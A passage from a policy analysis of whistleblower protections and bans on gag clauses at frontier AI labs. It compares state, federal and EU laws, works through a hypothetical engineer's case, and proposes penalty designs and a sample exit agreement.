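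Employees can enforce this section themselves, whereas only the SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17(a). In California, a covered employee who sues can ask a court for a temporary order by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee whom the company has punished has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

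The section sets no fine, but penalties under other state laws remain available. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees. This makes suing less expensive, but it gives someone who has only signed a contract with a gag clause little reason to sue.

The law's notice requirement may do more for most staff. Developers must either keep a notice of these rights on display, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send one every year and have each covered employee acknowledge it. California's notices reach people while they are still in the job, whereas those the SEC obtained from KBR and BlueLinx went out after the agency had found a violation. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who makes a report monthly updates.

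### The same words in Illinois, and none in New York

Illinois's ban is nearly the same as California's, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of disclosures. The whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, a year before the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

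SB 315 copied California's ban on gag clauses but not its enforcement terms. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, but only for listed failures, such as not reporting a safety incident, and writing a gag clause is not listed. The Act creates no right for individuals to sue, and it lacks California's provisions on legal fees, temporary orders and the burden of proof. The ban could still help an employee whose employer sued over the contract, but it does much less to make companies rewrite their contract templates.

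The Illinois ban, however, is broader than California's in one way. Both states forbid contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by the state's general whistleblower law. California's general law protects reports of lawbreaking, while Illinois's also protects reports of conduct that the employee believes in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". If a safety tester in Chicago thinks a model could lead to ten deaths, the developer may not use a contract to stop the tester from telling a government agency. California's ban would not apply to the same contract unless the tester also suspected a violation of the law, because ten deaths is below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

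The Illinois general law also lets employees who are not safety staff sue if their employer retaliates.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and lets any member of the public report them too. An employee could report this way, but the Act would not protect them from dismissal or from a lawsuit over an NDA. Its section titled "Loss of equity" provides only that a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage, and does not address exit papers like OpenAI's.

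New York employees do have some protection under section 740 of the state's labour law, which applies to every industry. It forbids retaliation against current and former employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. A company contract that set the same condition for reports to the SEC would unlawfully impede them.

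The three states' AI laws differ a good deal on gag clauses. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws as substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, which is fair for safety reporting. Despite these differences on gag clauses, a lab with offices in several states may find it easiest to put California's protections in every contract.

### What Congress is considering

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. His office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, linked the bill to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance agreements and NDAs, which it said had a chilling effect. In July 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill as in committee. By then, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed an amendment that would add nearly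 the same terms to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers more people and more subjects than SB 53. Its original text would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their role. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be catastrophic or of a listed kind.

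A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation.

The bill's last provision bars any agreement from waiving or altering these rights and remedies. An employer could not use a signed NDA as a defense in a retaliation case, or force the case into arbitration first. But the employer could legally keep issuing the NDA, which would still discourage employees from reporting.

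Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but make this criticism in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They work with two nonprofits, one of which advises AI whistleblowers. They propose a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, on any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" a protected report. Because that test depends on how an employee would read the clause, it would settle many of the arguments about unenforced and ambiguous wording that the SEC's orders left open. The bill includes no fines for retaliation, so they also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue.

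Gitau and colleagues' other main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could point to any measure it took, however slight, and argue that the report was not protected. They trace the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to the law that has long protected federal government employees, which doesn't require proof of a bad response. Their objection is convincing, because a researcher often knows that a test went badly without knowing what the executives decided to do about it.

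Equity is a further problem, because it is unclear whether double back pay would include it. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash half, double back pay for a lost year would be:

2 × ($557,000 ÷ 2) = $557,000

The doubling, which is meant to more than compensate the engineer, would only replace what they would have earned. With equity included, the sum would be about $1.1 million.

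A second federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, could take away whistleblower protections. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June 2026 discussion draft from Rep. Trahan's office, its whistleblower terms protect only reports of a violation of federal AI law. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. SB 53 and SB 315 apply only to companies that develop such models, so courts might well find that the override removed their bans on gag clauses. Illinois's and New York's general whistleblower laws would survive, because the draft exempts laws of general application.

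### The European approach

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, from product safety to data protection. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former staff, job applicants and people working for contractors and suppliers.

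The EU Whistleblower Directive restricts gag clauses in three ways. Article 21 protects people from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. Under Article 24, no agreement or policy can waive the rights the Directive grants. Article 23 requires penalties for anyone who hinders a report or tries to, which is similar to the SEC's ban on impeding one. Each EU country sets its own penalties, so the deterrent varies.

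The Directive is also the only one of these five measures that can protect a public disclosure. A person may go to the press if they have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public. They may also do so if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

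The Directive's protections depend on a breach, which includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as well as conduct that plainly violates them. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. A dangerous model is therefore more likely to involve a breach in Europe than in the United States. It is less clear how far the Directive helps an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer sells the model in Europe, because a country's employment and contract laws usually apply to work done there.

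### Older laws that already reach AI labs

Several older American laws limit gag clauses at any employer, but most of them protect people only when they report something unlawful.

**Trade secrets.** The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy that mentions it. An employer that doesn't do so cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee in a federal trade-secret case. The sanction is mild because the employer can still sue for ordinary damages.

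**Unlawful conduct at work.** California broadened its 2019 law on NDAs in 2022. Under the new version, a separation agreement cannot stop a departing employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace with anyone, including journalists. An agreement with a non-disparagement clause must include a sentence preserving that right. OpenAI used to make departing employees promise never to criticise the company. That agreement would have needed the sentence, but the sentence would not have freed anyone to criticise the company's lawful safety decisions.

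The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the federal board that enforces the Act held that an employer broke it by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. As under the SEC's rule, the offer alone was a violation. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the broader reasoning, and the board's members, whom the president appoints, have often reversed their predecessors' decisions. The Act also excludes supervisors and managers, and it may not protect warnings about a model's danger to the public, which are not usually about working conditions.

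**Federal contractors.** Companies that sell to the US government generally may not require employees to sign confidentiality agreements that restrict them from reporting contract-related waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. They must also tell employees that any such restrictions in older agreements no longer apply. A separate statute, which Gitau and colleagues cite as a precedent, forbids contractors to retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing, including substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Employees cannot waive this protection by contract. For a lab with federal contracts, this statute may be the most useful of the older laws, although a court might require a link between the danger and the contract.

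### An engineer with a lawful but dangerous model

Suppose an engineer maintains training software at a lab in San Francisco. The engineer sees test results suggesting that an unreleased model would give criminals expert help breaking into hospital networks, and thinks ten patients could die in an attack. The lab has followed its published safety framework, told its investors about the risk and added some filters. It plans to release the model next month. Nobody has broken a law, and the engineer's NDA covers all test results.

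Rule 21F-17(a) does not help an employee who reports to a regulator here, because there is no possible securities violation. California's general whistleblower law and the trade-secret immunity both require a suspected violation of law.

SB 53 does not protect the engineer, for three reasons. Maintaining software is probably not a safety role, ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk, and people would be carrying out the attack. The third reason would rule out even a safety tester who expected a thousand deaths. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, but it covers help given to human attackers only if they are making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

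The engineer would be better protected in some other states. New York's general labour law would probably forbid retaliation if the engineer had first tried to raise the matter internally. Illinois's general law would too. The federal bill would protect the report in every state, but only if the engineer could show that adding some filters was not an appropriate response.

**A report to an outside evaluator.** None of the American AI laws lists private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports, though their researchers may understand the results better than any official. The NDA therefore applies unless sharing results with them is part of the engineer's job. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 was partly about this kind of contact.

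As an unusual exception, Illinois's general whistleblower law protects disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the disclosure. An evaluator under contract with the lab could fit this description, though it seems nobody has tested this in court. The lab might also learn the engineer's identity.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the US Commerce Department that tests models, is presumably a "federal authority" under SB 53. A safety tester would therefore be protected for taking evidence of a catastrophic risk to the Center, but not for sending the same evidence to METR.

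Evaluators' own staff face a similar gap. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill leaves out a researcher whose organisation tests a lab's model through a partnership, because the researcher works for the organisation and not for the lab. But the draft text of *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would allow developers to impose only narrowly tailored confidentiality terms on licensed auditors. If auditors found that a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to refer it to the attorney general within seven days.

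No American law discussed here protects the engineer for reporting to a journalist. California lets employees talk to the press about unlawful acts at work, and labour law lets them talk about working conditions, but a lawful decision to release a dangerous model is neither. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting public disclosure if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious, with an exception for classified information. They acknowledge that this would be new in the United States. A lab would reasonably object that an article describing how the model helps attackers could cause harm, which is a good reason to protect only disclosures that leave out dangerous details.

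The table shows whether each law would protect this engineer from punishment for a report, assuming that the engineer worked somewhere the law applied.

| Law | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17(a) | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | No, though it protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk | No | No |
| Illinois general whistleblower law | Yes | Possibly, if under contract with the lab | No |
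| New York general labour law | Probably, after trying to tell the employer | No | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Only if the lab responded inadequately | Probably not | No |
| Great American AI Act, if passed | No | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only with reason to suspect an AI Act breach | No | Only with reason to suspect a breach, and under further conditions |
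| Trade-secret immunity | No | No | No |
| California law on workplace NDAs | No | No | No |
| Federal labour law | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Federal contractor law | Possibly, if the lab has federal contracts | No | No |

An engineer without statutory protection could still argue under *Rumery* that public policy bars the company from enforcing the NDA over a warning to a public authority, but only after making the report and being sued.

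## Which parts of the SEC model would work for AI labs?

Legislators writing rules for AI labs could copy most of the SEC's approach. The SEC bans even clauses that only discourage reports, protects almost anyone, and often makes companies write to people who signed the old terms. Penalties and awards would need more thought. The SEC's usual penalties are very small compared with the equity that lab employees hold, and it can pay awards only because it collects large sums from companies that broke the law.

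### Ban clauses for what they may deter

An AI law could simply make gag clauses unenforceable, as the main federal bill does. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* suggests this might be less controversial than a ban. But a company loses nothing by keeping an unenforceable clause. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping NDAs still discourage whistleblowing because employees don't know the terms are unenforceable.

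The ban that Gitau and colleagues drafted for the federal bill would forbid "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" a restrictive agreement. "Maintaining" is a useful addition. California's SB 53 lacks it, so its ban may not cover a 2023 exit agreement that a lab leaves in force.

A ban should also mention contracts explicitly. LawAI criticised an early draft of SB 53 for covering only a company's rules and policies, which would probably have left out an NDA negotiated with one person. The final law covers contracts too, as OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out.

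Labs could fairly complain that they cannot predict how an employee will read a contract. KBR did not learn that its statement was unlawful until the SEC investigated. A law could solve this by supplying a model sentence and treating any agreement as lawful if it includes that sentence and nothing that contradicts it. California already requires employers to add a set sentence to some agreements, and *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) recommends this requirement as an example for Congress. The condition about contradictions is essential because several companies in the SEC's cases had a carve-out and another clause that undid it.

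### Name the clauses that expose people

A general ban leaves room to argue about whether it covers each type of clause. For example, SB 53 uses the word "prevent", which leaves room to argue about notice requirements. Legislators could avoid years of such arguments by explicitly banning approval requirements, notice requirements and no-complaint statements.

The D. E. Shaw case is a good reason for AI whistleblower rules to cover no-complaint statements. The SEC found that about 400 people leaving the hedge fund manager had to sign one to receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. Those benefits are much closer to a lab's equity than to ordinary severance. The law firm Littler notes that the SEC also identified at least one former employee whom D. E. Shaw had discouraged from communicating, which the SEC had not done in other recent cases.

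A lab has a better reason than most employers to want to know when someone has reported to an agency. If a researcher gives an agency test results that explain how a model could help attackers, the lab's security staff will want to know where the file is, but they don't need to know who sent it. The law could let the agency tell the lab what kind of material the agency has, if this would not reveal the source.

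A lab could also keep asking departing staff about lawsuits over pay or dismissal, as long as the question excludes reports to the government. Lawyers may word agreements to avoid any list of banned clauses, so the rule should set a general ban and name specific clauses only as examples, as the SEC's rule does.

### Ban award waivers, even before there are awards

A ban on award waivers matters only if whistleblowers can earn awards. SB 53 and the main federal AI bill don't offer any. Lab employees can already earn an award from the SEC if what they report involves a securities violation. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes bills in Congress that would create a similar award programme for reports of illegal exports, including AI chips sent to China.

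Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend that AI whistleblowers receive at least the share of sanctions that the SEC pays, which is 10% to 30%. Money was a motive in 27% of their cases, although only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a process that could have paid them. The sample includes only well-known people who reported, so it cannot show how many of their silent colleagues would have reported for an award. Beri and Baker also rely on economic theory, in which the best reward rises with what the company gains by breaking the law and what the whistleblower loses by reporting. At an AI lab, both the company's gains and the whistleblower's losses could be very large.

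If AI whistleblowers were paid a percentage of fines, as SEC whistleblowers are, their awards could be small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its AI law. A 30% award from the maximum fine would be $300,000, or about six and a half months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. If a dangerous decision broke no law, the whistleblower would get no award because there would be no fine.

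Legislators might therefore leave awards out, especially if they fear speculative tips, but they should still ban the waivers. The ban would protect SEC awards now and stop labs from adding waivers as soon as a new programme starts, as Health Net did.

### Cover contractors, investors and outside evaluators

The SEC could act against J.P. Morgan Securities because the SEC's rule protects any individual, including clients as well as employees. According to the SEC (2024), at least 362 clients signed the firm's release, for payments of about $1,000 to $165,000. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was narrower. According to Gitau and colleagues, more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that Act were dismissed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress amended the Act in 2010.

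AI labs depend heavily on outsiders to test their models. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, observed that many contracted evaluators had signed NDAs and had no whistleblower protection. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. Unpaid testers and investors who see test results would be protected if they had such an agreement. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further by covering suppliers and the whistleblower's family, and it would void any NDA that limits a protected report.

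Labs might respond by letting fewer outsiders test their models. This is a serious concern because much of that access is voluntary, and a model that no outsider has tested may be more dangerous. To reduce this risk, the law could protect only reports to the government, so that labs could still stop evaluators from publishing their results or sharing them with rivals. A lab that shut out testers because they might go to a regulator would also give legislators a reason to make access compulsory.

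Banning gag clauses would not stop a lab from cutting off a tester who reports. Sayidali and colleagues warn that labs can do this through their terms of service, but accept that breaking those terms can be a fair reason to lose access. A law could treat the loss of access like a dismissal, requiring the lab to prove that it would have cut off the tester even without the report.

### Write to former staff and check every template

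The law firm Seyfarth says SEC settlements normally required companies to notify past signers and revise their agreements. The SEC did not order J.P. Morgan to do either because the bank had already changed its release and written to the 362 clients. Monolith also wrote to former employees (Holland & Knight, 2023), and the SEC took this into account when it set the penalty.

Notices should be easier for an AI lab to send than they were for KBR. Many former employees still hold shares in the lab, so it needs their current addresses to contact them about share sales. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends notices for current staff too. SB 53 already requires notices to current staff, but it does not require developers to notify former employees who left with an old agreement.

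Old wording can remain in use after a company corrects it, as happened at Foot Locker, and Freshfields warns that regional offices may keep their own versions. An AI law could require a senior officer to certify each year that the lab has checked all its templates, including those for consultants and evaluators.

Arnow-Richman and colleagues would also make organisations disclose their NDAs and have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collect and study them. If OpenAI had been required to file its exit papers, a regulator could have found the threat to vested equity years before journalists did. Labs may not want to file contracts that describe how they protect their secrets, but a standard exit agreement rarely contains technical details, and the lab could black out any that appear.

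### Make the penalty fit the money at stake

Suppose that 300 people leave a lab over several years and all sign an exit agreement with an unlawful gag clause. This example assumes that each person holds $2 million in vested equity, that the agreement puts all of it at risk, and that the regulator fines the lab once for each signature. The equity figure is close to what Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked by refusing to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put that at nearly $2 million. The 300 people would hold:

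300 × $2 million = $600 million

Debevoise calculates that Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each agreement. The table applies that rate and several higher ones to the lab.

| Basis for the rate | Fine per signer | Fine for 300 signers | Share of the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot Locker, 2026 | $1,000 | $300,000 | 0.05% |
| Several companies in September 2024 | $9,750 | $2.9 million | 0.5% |
| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | $25,000 | $7.5 million | 1.3% |
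| J.P. Morgan, 2024 | $49,700 | $14.9 million | 2.5% |
| Proposed maximum, lower figure | $510,962 | $153 million | 26% |
| Proposed maximum, higher figure | $1,116,140 | $335 million | 56% |

The D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan rates are upper limits. The D. E. Shaw rate divides the whole penalty by about 400 departing employees, although the case also covered agreements that new employees signed. The J.P. Morgan rate uses the minimum number of signers, 362. Monolith's penalty was about $10,200 for each of the 22 agreements that Willkie counts, so the September 2024 rate was not unusual for an award waiver.

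The last two rates come from NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step in SEC's Enforcement*, which argues that the SEC should impose the full $510,962 or $1,116,140 for each contract because the company signed each one separately. A lab would certainly take penalties that large seriously, but they would be harsh for a company that had copied a bad template and never used it against anyone.

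The fine does not need to match the equity, because the lab gains some people's silence from the clause, not $600 million. That silence is hard to price. If the lab sees a 10% chance of a penalty, the expected cost at the September 2024 rate is about $290,000. That is more than enough to justify rewriting a template, but it would do little to deter a lab with something serious to hide.

Higher rates could also help regulators find the contracts, because a $300,000 fine is too small to lead to an SEC award. If the fine were $2.9 million, an employee who sent the SEC this lab's agreement could receive roughly $290,000 to $880,000.

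If Congress applied Gitau and colleagues' proposed fine of up to 1% of revenue to gag clauses, a lab with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation. If each of 300 signed agreements counted as a separate violation, the maximum would be $15 billion, three times the lab's revenue. The law should therefore specify whether each template or each signed agreement counts as a violation.

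A fixed fine per signer plus a share of the money that the contract put at risk would be better targeted. With illustrative rates of $10,000 and 10%, the lab would pay:

300 × ($10,000 + 10% × $2 million) = $63 million

A lab that used the same clause without threatening anyone's equity would pay only $3 million. Private shares have no daily market price, but the regulator could use the price from the latest employee share sale.

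However, a fine does not return employees' shares. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to name equity clawbacks as unlawful retaliation, so that employees would not have to rely on a court to interpret general wording that way.

### Let more than one agency enforce the ban

A ban that depends on one agency can weaken when that agency's leaders change their priorities, as the recent drop in SEC cases suggests. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reminded companies that employees fired for raising AI concerns could still sue under state law, despite the SEC's change of emphasis.

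For NDAs in general, Arnow-Richman and colleagues recommend coordinated enforcement by the FTC and several labour agencies. An AI law could let the Labor Department and state attorneys general enforce it, and let people who signed a gag clause sue. A fixed payment of perhaps $5,000 to each signer would give them a reason to sue, which SB 53 does not. Ganz and Koch similarly prefer penalties to go to the person harmed.

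Labs could then face different interpretations of the same sentence and several penalties for the same contract. Lawyers might also sue over trivial defects to collect fees. Legislators could reduce these problems by having one agency write the model wording for all agencies and by deducting penalties already paid from later ones. They could also give a lab 30 days to correct a clause before a private lawsuit. That grace period should apply only once, and never after a lab has threatened to enforce the clause, because otherwise labs could keep their gag clauses until somebody complained.

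### Would freer reporting leak dangerous details?

A law that protected every disclosure would be dangerous. LawAI points out that a company could then obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one employee with access to them. Publishing evidence of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

LawAI proposes limiting protection, if necessary, to reports made to a government office that can handle them securely. This could also reduce leaks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that people who find a dangerous AI capability may publish too early if they have no trusted place to report it.

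The office would attract spies and hackers. For checking compliance with treaties, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that employees report in person at a physically secure building and disclose very little information. Everyone's visit could last the same amount of time so that nobody could identify the whistleblower. Such visits would be impractical for a company with 100,000 employees, but a lab could manage them for its safety team.

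Advocates have not settled whether the law should protect public disclosures. Ganz and Koch advised against it in their July 2026 guide because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. In a paper on the federal bill that same month, they and two colleagues proposed protecting public disclosures under certain conditions. Legislators can ban gag clauses on reports to the government without resolving this question.

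### Would weak tips swamp a small office?

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this worry in a laboratory. Participants played employers who could misbehave, employees who could report them, and prosecutors who could investigate. In one version, filing any report protected an employee from dismissal. Employees reported more misconduct, but unproductive employees also filed unfounded reports to keep their jobs. Prosecutors then responded to reports less often, and the fall in misconduct that the researchers had predicted did not happen. Unfounded reports were much rarer when employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct.

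This is good evidence that job protection can attract weak claims, but it is less relevant to bans on gag clauses, because banning a clause does not protect anyone's job and people who have already left have no job to protect.

An AI office would still need enough people to read its tips, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has too few. They suggest an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable cause before they file. An AI office could have far fewer tips to read if most came from insiders. If 10,000 people had inside access to advanced models and 2% of them reported each year, ten analysts would each receive 20 reports a year. The public could send far more, so the office would need to read insiders' reports first. A lawyer could confirm an anonymous tipster's job without naming them.

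Ganz and Koch add that the office needs technical experts and deadlines for replying. The EU requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Deadlines can strain a small staff, but doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent to reporting in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases.

### What if the danger breaks no law?

The SEC looks for violations of securities law, while an AI safety office might receive a convincing report about a lawful decision. Some proposals would protect such reports. LawAI cites a Colorado bill that covers substantial risks to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law".

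Employees may still struggle to know which dangers qualify. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that experts disagree widely about AI risks, so a "substantial and specific danger" may be hard to prove. It mentions a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, but that test is so broad that a lab could hardly predict what its staff might disclose. A safer rule would keep the "substantial and specific danger" standard but protect employees who reasonably believe such a danger exists, even if they turn out to be wrong.

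The harder problem is that the office could not fine the lab for breaking a duty that does not exist, though it might question the lab, alert other agencies or tell legislators about the gap in the law. Ganz and Koch think that having an agency with the power to act is as important as the whistleblower protections. A ban on gag clauses would therefore be useful before a country sets safety duties for AI labs, but considerably more useful afterwards.

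### A sample exit agreement

The following invented agreement combines terms from the SEC's cases with the kind of threat that OpenAI's exit papers contained.

| Clause | Wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidentiality | You will not disclose any non-public information about the Company without its written consent. | An approval requirement with no exception for regulators |
| 2. Authorities | You will tell the Company five days before you speak to any government agency. | A notice requirement that identifies the whistleblower |
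| 3. Criticism | You will never criticise the Company to anyone. | Covers reports of misconduct as well as public criticism |
| 4. Complaints | You confirm that you have made no complaint to any court or agency. | A no-complaint statement that makes an earlier whistleblower lie or confess |
| 5. Awards | You give up any payment that results from a government investigation. | An award waiver |
| 6. Equity | If you break this agreement, the Company may cancel your vested equity or exclude you from share sales. | Threatens much more money than ordinary severance |
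| 7. Secrecy | You will not reveal that this agreement exists. | Stops the signer from showing it to a regulator |
| 8. Documents | You will return all documents and keep no copies. | May leave a whistleblower without evidence |

A lab could protect its secrets with this version instead:

1. **Secrets.** You will keep the Company's trade secrets confidential, including model weights, source code, unpublished training methods and security measures.
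2. **Reports.** Nothing in this or any other Company agreement or policy limits your right to report a possible violation of law, or a danger to the public, to a government authority. You do not need permission, and you do not have to tell the Company before or afterwards. You may also consult your own lawyer.
3. **Security.** If your report includes details that could help someone cause serious harm, ask the authority how to deliver them safely. This agreement does not permit you to copy model weights or passwords.
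4. **Claims.** You confirm that you have no lawsuit against the Company over pay or dismissal. This does not cover reports to a government authority, and you should not tell the Company about any.
5. **Awards.** You may accept any award from a government authority.
6. **Equity.** Your vested equity is yours whether or not you sign. The Company will not cancel it, buy it back or exclude you from a share sale because you made a report or criticised the Company.
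7. **This agreement.** You may show this agreement to anyone.
8. **Documents.** You will return the Company's devices and documents, but you may give a government authority or your lawyer copies of documents that are relevant to a report.

The new version has no non-disparagement clause. The lab can still sue over false statements that damage its reputation, and the first clause still covers the information a competitor would want most. The second clause applies to all the lab's documents because a good exit agreement would not help someone who had also signed a restrictive NDA when they joined. It also protects reports about dangers that break no law.

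The security clause carries the most legal risk. SEC examiners have looked for limits on the kinds of information employees may give the authorities, and none of the settlements described here approved an exception for model weights. A lab could argue that investigators seldom need the weights and can demand them from the company if they do. The lab should treat the sentence about safe delivery as advice and take action only against people who copy weights or passwords.

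The lab could still sue a former employee who gave its trade secrets to a journalist or an outside evaluator. To let staff warn an evaluator such as METR, the lab could name that evaluator in the second clause, provided it could store the material securely.
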